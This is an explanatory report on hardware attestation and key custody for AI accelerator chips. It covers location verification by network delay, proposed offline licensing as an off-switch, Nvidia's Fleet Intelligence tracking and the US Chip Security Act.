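# Who should hold the keys for AI chip attestation, and how a later administration could repurpose the system

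## What is hardware attestation, and which keys does it rest on?

Hardware attestation lets a chip prove facts about itself to someone who cannot inspect it in person. The chip produces a signed statement about its identity, its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) or some other part of its state, and a remote party checks the signature. The technique is older than the current interest in AI. Google uses a version of it to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many video games use a related device to catch cheats. This report concerns AI accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, that developers use to train and run large AI models.

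Governments took an interest because of export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. But according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), exporters and officials have no reliable way to find out who holds a chip once it has gone abroad. A location check would help officials find diverted chips, and a chip that needed a current licence to run would be of little use to a smuggler who could not renew the licence. Both ideas depend on secret keys, so whoever can sign with those keys can decide whether a chip is trusted, altered or stopped.

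### Signatures and certificates

To make digital signatures, a signer generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. A signing algorithm takes a message and the private key and returns a short number, the signature. A checking algorithm takes the message, the signature and the public key and returns yes or no. If anyone alters a single character of the message, the check fails. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one with today's computers.

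The checker still has to know whose public key it is. A certificate links a public key to a description of its owner, and is signed by someone the checker already trusts. Certificates can form a chain, so if A certifies B and B certifies C, a checker who starts with only A's public key can verify B's key and then C's. The key at the top of the chain is the root key. It has no certificate from anyone higher up, so the checker must get its public half some other way.

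### One attestation, step by step

The standard vocabulary for attestation comes from *RFC 9334*, published in 2023 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. A device (the attester) produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the device.

For AI chips, a well-studied case is Nvidia's H100, though much of the detail comes from outsiders. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the process together by intercepting the exchanges between Nvidia's software and the chip, because the company keeps most of the relevant code closed. Their account and the shorter one in *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on running AI workloads in protected environments, give roughly this sequence:

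1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, a nonce, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip puts the nonce into a report together with its measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of firmware or a configuration. The H100's report has 64 records for them.
3. The chip signs the report with an attestation key. It derives this key when it starts up, by mixing a secret fused into its silicon with measurements of its firmware. The chip's permanent device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
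4. The verifier collects five certificates, two from the chip and three from Nvidia's driver, and checks the signatures up to Nvidia's root. It discards the root certificate that the driver supplied and uses its own copy, since a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks an Nvidia server whether any certificate has lost its validity.
5. The verifier checks the signature on the report, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
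6. It compares the measurements with a list of approved values, which it takes from files that carry signatures of their own. A mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

(In practice the verifier checks the certificates before it asks for the report. The logic is the same.)

The nonce stops an owner from recording a good report, loading altered firmware and then passing off the recording as a current report. The comparison in step 6 is a separate check, and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which documents the output of the company's verifier, lists the nonce match and the measurement match as separate results.

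A chip that passes attestation has shown that it holds a key with a valid Nvidia certificate and that it started up with firmware on the approved list. The result does not identify the chip's owner or the AI model on it, and approved firmware can still have flaws. Gu and colleagues also note that the security model leaves out sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the wiring. It also leaves out availability, so whoever controls the host computer can cut the chip off and the verifier will get no answer.

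### Five kinds of key

The exchange above uses a device identity key and a root key. A third key controls which firmware the chip accepts, and the proposals for location checks and operating licences add two more.

| Key | What it does | Where the private half sits | Replaceable after sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | Ties an attestation to one chip | In fuses inside the chip | No |
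| Root key | Certifies, through intermediate certificates, that device identity keys belong to genuine chips | With the manufacturer | In principle, with new certificates and updated verifiers |
| Firmware-signing key | Makes a chip accept new firmware | With the manufacturer | Not by the owner |
| Licence-signing key (proposed) | Lets a chip run, or run above some limit | With the licence provider | Not in the main published designs |
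| Landmark-server keys | Authenticate the servers that time a chip's replies | With the servers' operator | Yes, as on any server |

Nvidia burns the device identity key into the H100 during manufacture, and only one security processor on the chip can read it. Nobody can change the key, so if it leaks, Nvidia revokes its certificate, and verifiers that check for revocation stop trusting that chip. The attestation key can change, because the chip derives it from firmware measurements as well as from the fused secret.

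The root key looks easier to replace. Its public half is stored in verifier software, so a new keyholder could in principle publish a new root and issue new certificates for the identity keys in already deployed chips. This is an inference from how certificate chains work, and Nvidia does not offer it as a service. For its external roots of trust, which are separate security chips that guard a device's start-up, Nvidia supports only attestation certificates that lead to its own root (NVIDIA, 2026).

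Firmware works differently because it can change while Nvidia keeps the authority to approve it. The H100 starts from read-only code that checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, which then checks the next. Some of this firmware arrives with ordinary driver updates, so Nvidia can change how a chip behaves years after the sale, and the owner can't install a substitute without Nvidia's signature. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Nvidia has kept a way to rotate the signing key, because it documents so little of the design.

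No AI chip on the market is known to need a government's licence to run, so the licence-signing key exists only in proposals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the provider signs licences with a private key and each chip stores the matching public key in memory that nobody can modify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of such mechanisms, describes a detailed circuit design that goes further and hardwires the public keys into the chip at the factory. Hardwiring protects the chip against counterfeit licences, but it also fixes the choice of licensor for the life of the chip, unless the designers build in a way to transfer the role.

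### Location from delay

Satellite positioning is a poor fit for chips in data centres because the signals often do not get through the building, and researchers have built equipment for about $200 that fakes them. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes the main alternative. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, that time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

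Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 200 × *t* km, half of it outward and half of it back, so

maximum distance = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100 × *t* km.

A 10 ms round trip therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. The time the chip spends computing its signature adds to the measured round trip, which can loosen this limit but never make it too tight. With several landmark servers, the verifier draws a circle around each and looks for the chip where the circles overlap. IETF (2026) uses the same fibre speed in a draft format for reporting a device's location.

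The result is only an upper bound on distance. A fast reply rules out distant places, but a slow one could come from almost anywhere, because internet traffic takes detours and queues. IAPS gives an average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai of about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. The formula converts 356 ms into a limit of 35,600 km, which excludes nowhere on Earth, since no two points on the surface are more than about 20,000 km apart. Officials could treat every slow reply as suspect, and IAPS suggests a hard time limit of this kind, but honest owners with poor connections would then fail too.

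Location is also harder to verify near borders. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdańsk would need a chip's reply in under 1 ms to rule out that the chip is in Kaliningrad. Data centres near a restricted country would need nearby landmarks and good connections to them.

A cheat might also use a connection faster than the verifier assumes. Radio signals travel at about 300,000 km per second, roughly 50% faster than light in fibre, so a chip on a private radio or satellite link could answer within 10 ms from up to 1,500 km away. The verifier can close this gap by using the higher speed in the formula, since no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, but this causes more false alarms. Based on its own trials with real connection times, IAPS thought that genuine chips might then fail in more than half of cases.

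Finally, the method locates a key and assumes that the key is still in its original chip. Someone with physical access to a smuggled chip might extract its key and load it onto another device in an approved country, which could then respond as if it were the smuggled chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

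### Verification and enforcement

Everything described so far is verification, which reports facts about a chip without changing what it can do. If a chip in Malaysia stops responding, someone has to decide whether to call the owner, send an inspector or do nothing. With enforcement, the hardware itself blocks or limits some uses. The difference matters in the political argument because Nvidia has defended its products by denying that they contain "kill switches", and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a 2025 news report, points out that timing a chip's replies does not require one.

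Offline licensing is the clearest example of enforcement. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, the provider signs a licence that names one chip, carries a serial number and permits a set amount of computation. The chip checks the signature against its stored public key, and rejects the licence if it names another chip or if its serial number shows that it is old. A meter then counts the computation, and when the allowance runs out the chip shuts down or slows until its owner obtains another licence. One proposal in Ansari's survey would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its performance. Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock features of processors they already own, is a loose commercial precedent.

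A designer can combine the two functions. IAPS discusses "region locking", where a chip stops working or loses some abilities if nobody can verify its location. This uses the same measurement as a purely informational system, but now a slow network connection can switch off a lawful owner's machine.

### How close these mechanisms are to use

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy sorts 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware into four levels of readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering work but no new fundamental research. Mechanisms at the third level require research and development, and are plausible but lack working prototypes. "Speculative" mechanisms have no clear way to be built. One researcher rated the mechanisms by reviewing published work, not by testing hardware, and used the more cautious assessment wherever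 sources disagreed.

Attestation is rated near-term where a regulator builds on features that Nvidia and others already sell to cloud customers, but as needing research where it must withstand a state that physically holds the chips. Ansari files it under verification, but he describes a certificate whose expiry makes the chip slow down or halt, which is enforcement. He also writes that protected operation on GPUs does not yet extend to several chips working together, a serious gap when large training runs use thousands. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system on Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation that encrypts the links between GPUs and attests to the arrangement. His objection therefore no longer holds as stated, though attesting to a whole training cluster is a much larger job.

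Location checks in software seem feasible in the near term, since developers have already demonstrated them on H100s with servers rented from Google. Versions that strongly resist tampering still need research. Cost estimates vary. IAPS's 2024 report put set-up and several years of maintenance below $1 million, while Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually.

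Licensing is further off. Ansari classes hardware off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licences as research, and calls remote disablement politically speculative because importing countries would object to a foreign power being able to turn off their chips. A licence also needs on-chip metering in order to count down. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

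## What can the holder of each key do?

Only the licence-signing key is meant for stopping chips. But the holder of the firmware-signing key can also stop them and do more, and in some designs so can whoever runs the landmark servers.

| Key | Proper use | Possible abuse by the holder | If an outsider steals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | Signs one chip's attestations | Little, as the owner normally cannot read it | Another device can pose as that chip |
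| Root key | Certifies genuine chips and, through lower keys, revokes compromised ones | Vouch for false chips or disown genuine ones | The thief can create false identities that pass certificate checks |
| Firmware-signing key | Approves security fixes and new functions | Add limits, reporting or a licence requirement to chips already sold | The thief can make altered firmware look genuine |
| Licence-signing key | Permits approved owners to run their chips | Refuse to renew a disfavoured owner's licences | The thief can issue unlimited licences, so the shut-off no longer works |
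| Landmark-server keys | Authenticate the servers that time a chip's replies | Report false distances, or ignore chosen chips | The thief can falsify locations |

### Vouching for chips and disowning them

A device identity key gives its holder the least power because it covers only one chip. The main worry is that someone could extract it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that it is unclear how well the H100 protects its key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sealed enclosure that would wipe the key if it detected tampering.

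The root key matters far more because its holder can certify an identity key that belongs to no real chip. A program on an ordinary computer could then sign attestations as if it were an approved GPU, and every certificate check would succeed. A list of the chips that exist would help expose the fraud, and Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose a central registry for other reasons. But a registry protects against the root keyholder only if someone else maintains it.

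The holder can also stop vouching for a genuine chip by revoking its certificate. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes a service that reports each certificate's status in real time. Nvidia needs the power to revoke certificates when keys leak, but it would work equally well against a chip whose owner had merely fallen out of favour.

A disowned chip can still compute, but anyone who checks it will no longer trust it. Nvidia describes attestation as the gatekeeper for confidential computing, in which the hardware protects a customer's data while the chip is working on it. A cloud company that sells this service to banks or hospitals could lose those customers if its chips began to fail attestation. Switching to a different verifier might not help. Intel lets customers of its attestation service check Nvidia GPUs locally, but the local verifier still gets its approved firmware values and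 certificate status from Nvidia.

Nvidia can also revoke its approval of a software version. According to its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, a revoked status means that the driver or the chip's start-up firmware is no longer usable, and the user has to switch to another version. This is a sensible way to retire firmware with a security flaw, but it also lets Nvidia push customers towards a new version that does something they don't want.

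### Changing what a chip does after the sale

Firmware can do most of what the other keys are for. An update can fix a flaw, or it can add a usage meter, a location check or a limit on some kinds of work. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, thinks a basic licence requirement would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the chip would not have to distinguish between types of work. He roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six.

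Someone still has to install the update. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to install it, or make it a condition of easier approval for future purchases. Manufacturers could also make it a condition of the warranty. Once an owner installs it, rollback protection can make the change permanent. The chip stores a minimum version number that can only increase, and it will not start with firmware older than that version.

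Some designs don't let the owner decide whether to update the firmware. In the system that Petrie and colleagues describe, a chip might have to install new firmware every three months or stop working, and whoever controls the rules could change the interval. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) similarly proposes a security module that blocks a chip without current firmware. The argument for compulsory updates is strong, because owners who want to evade a rule have good reason to keep flawed firmware. But compulsory updates also make the firmware-signing key work much like a licence-signing key. A signer who published nothing for three months would stop every chip, and one who wanted to stop a single customer's chips could write firmware that treats certain device identities differently.

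If outsiders steal this key, they can make modified firmware look legitimate, including firmware with the licence check removed. Owners who want to escape the restrictions would install it. Petrie points out that attackers might not need to steal anything if they could persuade an employee of the manufacturer to add a back door.

### How offline licensing works

With offline licensing, a chip needs no live connection to the licensor, and its owner can deliver the licence as a small file. The idea started as a broad proposal in two January 2024 reports, the CNAS report and one from the RAND Corporation. Petrie turned it into a specific design that needs only a firmware update if the chip has some fairly common security features. O'Gara and colleagues took their signed licence and its safeguards from this design.

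The owner sends the chip's device number to a regulator. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence with a usage allowance, which the chip adds to its meter. The chip permanently records the licence number so that the owner cannot use the licence twice. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops computing until it has another licence.

Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock, because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. His sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, a plausible speed for a data-centre GPU, this would last just under a week. A 90-day licence would need about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ cycles.

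Under this design, a chip that loses power also loses whatever remains of its current allowance, which is awkward for owners. Keeping the balance would require secure memory that the chip can rewrite but an outsider cannot, and current chips may not have it. Even the permanent record of used licences might not fit, since Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds of bits might be free. At one bit per licence, 90-day licences would use about 20 bits over five years, before counting any extra licences after restarts, while daily licences would use about 1,800, so limited memory favours long licences. Petrie alternatively suggests that the chip send the regulator a fresh random number at every start-up and wait for a signed reply, which would make the chip more dependent on the regulator being available.

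In this version, unlike in the hardwired designs, the regulator's public key is stored in the firmware, so the manufacturer can replace that key or remove the licence check by signing an update. A government that held only the licence-signing key would still depend on the company that signs the firmware.

### If the licence-signing key leaks or disappears

Petrie warns that chip owners who obtained the regulator's private key could write licences that look authentic. He suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, or some fraction of an approved group, such as two thirds. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design that puts thousands of separate licence-checking circuits into each chip. For this design, he also recommends different keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief who got one key could unlock only one batch.

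A thief who steals a licence key mostly gains the power to keep chips running. Chips stop when they lack a licence, and the thief can issue as many licences as anyone wants, so the legitimate holder can no longer shut chips off by withholding licences. If an attacker instead destroyed every copy of the key, nobody could issue another licence, and the chips would be permanently disabled once their allowances ran out. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another copy to guard.

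Recovery from a theft depends on where the chip stores the public key. If the key is hardwired, the chips in the affected batch would permanently accept the thief's licences. With Petrie's firmware version, the manufacturer could publish an update containing a new public key, but an owner using forged licences would have no reason to install it. Compulsory updates would solve this problem but give the firmware signer more power.

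### Why expiry works as an off-switch

The owner of a distant chip can block a signed stop message sent to turn it off, because the message has to pass through equipment that the owner controls. A smuggled chip may also be in an unknown place with no internet connection. Petrie and colleagues conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable form of remote off-switch.

If a chip needs regular renewals to keep running, an owner who cuts its connection also blocks the renewals, so the chip stops when its allowance runs out. The owner cannot forge a renewal without the private key. Engineers call this design a deadman's switch, after controls that halt a machine unless someone keeps holding them.

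An owner might still get around the licensing limits by stockpiling unused licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for an attestation that the old ones are spent before issuing more. Someone with physical access might also tamper with the meter or the halting mechanism. Petrie accepts that a firmware-only version is vulnerable to hardware attacks, but expects them to be expensive and hard to repeat across thousands of chips.

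Expiry is also slow. If a regulator gives each chip a licence of *L* days and the renewal dates are evenly spread, licences expire an average of *L*/2 days after the regulator stops renewing them, and the last expires after *L* days. For 90-day licences the average is 45 days, which would be of little use in an emergency. Shorter licences expire faster, but then a network failure or a fault at the licensing office stops lawful users sooner. Petrie's 2025 design therefore uses licences lasting days, which should leave time to restore a broken connection or deliver licences by other means.

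The shut-off can be gradual. Nvidia already enforces commercial licences in the software that lets several virtual machines (simulated computers) share a GPU. Each machine borrows a licence over the network when it starts. According to Nvidia's *Client Licensing User Guide*, the GPU starts at full capability and gets worse over time if no licence arrives. After 24 hours, the software caps the display at three frames per second, and CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on its GPUs, stops working. These limits are enforced in software, but a lock in the chip could work on the same principle.

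A licensor can withhold renewals from one owner or from everyone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents offline licensing as a way for governments or an international body to pause large-scale AI development. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) describe a model in which people affected by an AI agent (a system that acts with some independence) pay into funds for and against letting it continue. A formula gives more weight to the number of contributors than to their wealth, and the result becomes a signed licence for a limited amount of computation. But a chip can check only the signature, so a signer who ignored the result could keep the agent running or stop it.

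### Shutting off one customer without a licence

Landmark servers can create the same dependence when a chip restricts itself by location. Petrie and colleagues describe one arrangement in which the chip sends a message to a trusted landmark and times the reply.

If each message identifies the chip that sent it, the landmark's operator could work out which chips belong to a customer and stop answering them. Those chips would fail their location checks and restrict themselves, even though they had not moved. Each timely answer therefore works like a very short licence, although the design includes no formal licence. The customer might struggle to prove what had happened, because deliberate silence can look like a network fault.

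Petrie and colleagues suggest anonymous messages, so that the operator cannot tell which ones to ignore, and landmarks run by several states.

In a system that only reports location, a landmark that doesn't reply won't stop any chips from working, but it leaves the customer without proof of location, which officials might find as suspect as a slow reply. Avellar and Grunewald warn that anyone who controls a landmark can also falsify its timings directly, without tampering with the network. Some location methods still work when a certain share of the landmarks are compromised, but none of them helps if one dishonest operator runs all the landmarks.

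### A data centre with 10,000 chips

The table compares two hypothetical data centres whose owners officials have come to view unfavourably. The first has 10,000 chips that use Petrie's firmware design, each with a 90-day allowance. Its owner loads all the licences on day 0, runs the chips continuously and has no spare licences. The owner asks for renewal on day 80, and the regulator refuses. In the second data centre, the chips only report their location.

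| Day | Operating licences | Location reports only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All 10,000 chips start with 90-day allowances | All 10,000 chips start, and landmarks check them from time to time |
| 80 | The regulator refuses renewal, and the chips keep running | Officials can open an investigation, and the chips keep running |
| 81–89 | The chips run at full speed, but any that loses power cannot resume work | The chips run and can restart freely |
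| 90 | The meters reach zero and the chips halt | Nothing changes |
| 91 onwards | The chips stay idle until new licences arrive | The chips run unless someone stops them by other means |

The site might not keep running for the full ten days after the refusal. A power cut on day 85 would wipe all the allowances and stop the whole site five days early. The owner would also have to put off any maintenance that involved a restart, and could not license replacements for broken chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% per year. At that rate, a site of 10,000 GPUs would replace about 11 in 90 days, so power failures are the greater risk.

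Other assumptions give different results. If the licences expired on evenly spread dates, about 111 chips would stop each day after a refusal, and half would be idle by day 45. One spare 90-day licence per chip would postpone the shutdown from day 90 to day 180. If the firmware slowed unlicensed chips to 1% of normal speed instead of halting them, the data centre would do the work of 100 chips running at full speed.

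The chips would be undamaged, and new licences would restart them. But the regulator can shut down the site by doing nothing, so the owner has to win an appeal before day 90 to avoid losing any work. If an accident prevented the licensing office from issuing licences from day 80 to day 91, every chip would also stop, even though nobody had decided to refuse a licence.

Location reports require officials to take a further step, and the data centre keeps operating while they do. Avellar and Grunewald would have the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls, check suspicious results by video or inspection. The bureau can impose civil penalties itself, while the Department of Justice handles criminal charges. The delay gives an honest owner time to correct a mistake, but it also gives a smuggler time, and inspections can fail. In a 2026 case, US prosecutors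 accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers to convince inspectors that the originals had never left.

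## Who holds the keys today, and what would US law change?

Nvidia does nearly all the signing for its data-centre chips. It certifies the device identity keys, signs the firmware and supplies the reference data that even outside verifiers rely on. The chips' owner has the hardware, so it can choose whether to answer a verifier.

Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would give the US Commerce Department new powers over exported AI chips. The Act would require companies to account for their chips and would let the department ask for more later, but the versions published so far would not change who holds the keys.

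### Nvidia's own tracking system

Nvidia already runs a service, Fleet Intelligence, that can show where its chips are. The company introduced it in December 2025 as a tool for operators to monitor their GPUs' performance. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that it became generally available in May 2026, at no charge.

The operator installs open-source software called an agent on its servers. The agent reads data from the GPUs without changing anything and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the service works with three generations of chip, Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but uses cryptographic attestation only on the newer two. For an H100, then, the service seems to rely on whatever the operator's software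 reports, even though the chip can sign attestations.

Nvidia developed software that estimates location by combining GPU data with measurements of network delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. This sounds related to the landmark-server method, though TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will establish a chip's location in an audit.

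The agent also collects a lot of data that a location check doesn't need. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, lists power use, heat, how busy each GPU is and how well the links between GPUs perform. Most of this would be of little use to an export official, but anyone who read it could tell how heavily a customer was using its chips. Jacobs also reports Nvidia's assurance that the software only monitors, and cannot disable a GPU or change its behaviour. That assurance covers the agent, but Nvidia still signs the firmware and could in principle add restrictions through an update.

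Fleet Intelligence was voluntary at first, which made it weak against smuggling because an operator with something to hide could choose not to install it. Nvidia has since begun to require it of some customers. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced a wider rule requiring some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI computing to use the tool, so that Commerce Department auditors can verify which chips they have and where. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia told reporters that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company will also check customers' sites after delivery.

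The figure of 100,000 measures how widely operators have installed the agent, not how many diverted chips it would catch. Most chips that went to a smuggler's shell company will never have been enrolled. The system is more useful when a chip leaves an enrolled site, because the chip then drops out of the operator's inventory and somebody can ask why. Nvidia's leverage over operators who refuse is commercial, since it can withhold partner status or perhaps future sales. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for breaking the 30 November rule.

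It is also unclear who can see the data. TechRadar describes a tool that Nvidia uses to verify chips during government inspections, while TecnoAndroid describes one that customers use to prove their own compliance. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every user. That is hard to reconcile with Jacobs's account, in which the data go to Nvidia's cloud platform and the company can see if its chips turn up in forbidden regions. Perhaps Nvidia hosts some customers' data without the right to look at them. This matters because a government that wanted the location of every enrolled chip would go to whoever could read all the data.

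### The Chip Security Act in 2025

The US Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 8 May 2025, would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered AI chip before export. Export licence holders would have to report promptly any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The department could also keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the companion bill, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a week later with seven co-sponsors from both parties.

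The most open-ended part of Cotton's bill would give Commerce, working with the Department of Defense, a year to study further mechanisms. The study would have to cover "workload verification methods", which check what kind of computation a chip is doing, and ways to modify the functions of illicitly acquired chips, which could include switching them off. Besides countering smuggling, the mechanisms could serve any national security or foreign policy objective that the Secretary considered appropriate. If the Secretary then judged a mechanism appropriate, Commerce would have to require it within two years. The privacy protection was a single line instructing the Secretary to prioritise confidentiality when implementing these later requirements.

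### The revisions of 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The 3 March *Action Alert* (2026) from FDD Action, an advocacy group that backed the bill, lists location verification before export, a Commerce rule requiring companies to report credible information about diversion, and enforcement powers for the Bureau of Industry and Security. FDD Action's 25 March *Action Alert* (2026) also describes a protection for owners that Cotton's bill lacked, under which the required mechanisms would not affect how a chip functions and would not cover chips exported for uses other than AI.

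Huizenga then redrafted the Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, gives both companies and officials more flexibility. An exported chip would need some mechanism that reliably shows whether anyone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that the Secretary names. Timing a chip's replies to a "trusted landmark server" would qualify, as would periodic on-site audits. A company, normally one with its headquarters in the United States, could also comply by periodically stating that it can account for all its chips. The amendment calls these statements "attestations", but the company makes them and no chip signs them. A cloud provider might therefore comply without using any cryptography.

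| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification on each chip before export, within 180 days | A mechanism that can reveal diversion, within one year |
| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | Commerce may require a report when a mechanism fails to rule out diversion |
| Who supplies data for Commerce's record | Holders of export licences or other authorisations | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips |
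| Confidentiality | A priority when Commerce implements later mechanisms | A priority, along with cybersecurity, when Commerce develops later mechanisms; Commerce must also consult on secure data sharing |
| Further mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require those it finds appropriate |
| Kill switches | No clause | Nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require them |
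| Waiver | None | Possible, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

The reporting duty became optional in June, but more situations could trigger it. Cotton's bill required an exporter to report only if it had credible information that something was wrong. Under the amendment, a failed check could be enough, although companies would first get a reasonable time to repair the mechanism. Because slow networks can make chips fail a delay check, a rule like this could generate many reports about chips that had never moved.

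The department also gained access to more data. It could require information from Nvidia, as the designer, as well as from exporters, including "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms". This could plausibly cover certificates, device numbers and location logs. Stretching it to private signing keys would be harder to justify, because the department may ask only for what it needs to maintain its record.

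That record would include each chip's current end user, which location checks cannot identify. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia without anyone moving them. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that a Commerce rule in force since 19 November 2026 already requires licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Officials would need the cloud provider's customer records to know who is renting.

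The US House of Representatives amendment is more restrained than the original on further mechanisms. Huizenga dropped the required studies of workload verification and of modifying smuggled chips, along with the catch-all foreign policy aim. But the department would still have to examine any other method the Secretary thought appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, so officials could return to the same ideas without a new law. The department could also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

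A different administration would probably take some of these decisions. If the amendment became law on 1 January 2027, Commerce would have to send Congress its recommendations by 30 July, produce draft rules by 28 September and issue a final rule by 1 January 2028. The first study of further mechanisms would be due by 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next presidential inauguration. The department would then have up to two years to require whatever mechanisms the study had identified, and it would repeat the study each year for three years.

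### The kill-switch clause and the final bill

The June amendment includes rules of construction, which guide how courts and officials read a law. Under the first, nothing in the Act may be "construed to direct" the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would limit where a chip works, much like the region locking that IAPS discussed. The rule does not forbid such a requirement, so it might not restrain a later government that could rely on some other authority.

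It is not yet certain whether this clause will become law. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) had reported that a package of changes to the Senate bill would include the Chip Security Act. In November, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) described the Act as part of the Senate version and reported that the Trump administration had discussed the chip bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that pressure for tighter controls grew that month, and that Nvidia's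 chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during the month and returned 11 days later.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that negotiators needed to put the Act in the final defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites unnamed people who said that the chip bills had "minimal changes". The negotiators had not yet released the text, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. Eastland expects the Act to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which sounds closer to the flexible June text than to Cotton's original. The kill-switch clause will probably survive too, but a secondhand report of minimal changes does not confirm it.

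### What would happen to the keys

Neither Cotton's bill nor the June amendment assigns custody of any key, and FDD Action's summaries of the committee version mention no keyholder. The table shows what the June amendment would mean for each key on an Nvidia chip.

| Key | Who controls it now | Effect of the June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | Nvidia installs it, and the chip alone can use it | No change |
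| Root key | Nvidia | No change, though Commerce might come to rely on Nvidia's certificates |
| Firmware-signing key | Nvidia | No change, and Nvidia would sign any firmware that a new mechanism needed |
| Licence-signing key | Nobody, as no such scheme exists | The Act would not direct Commerce to create one |
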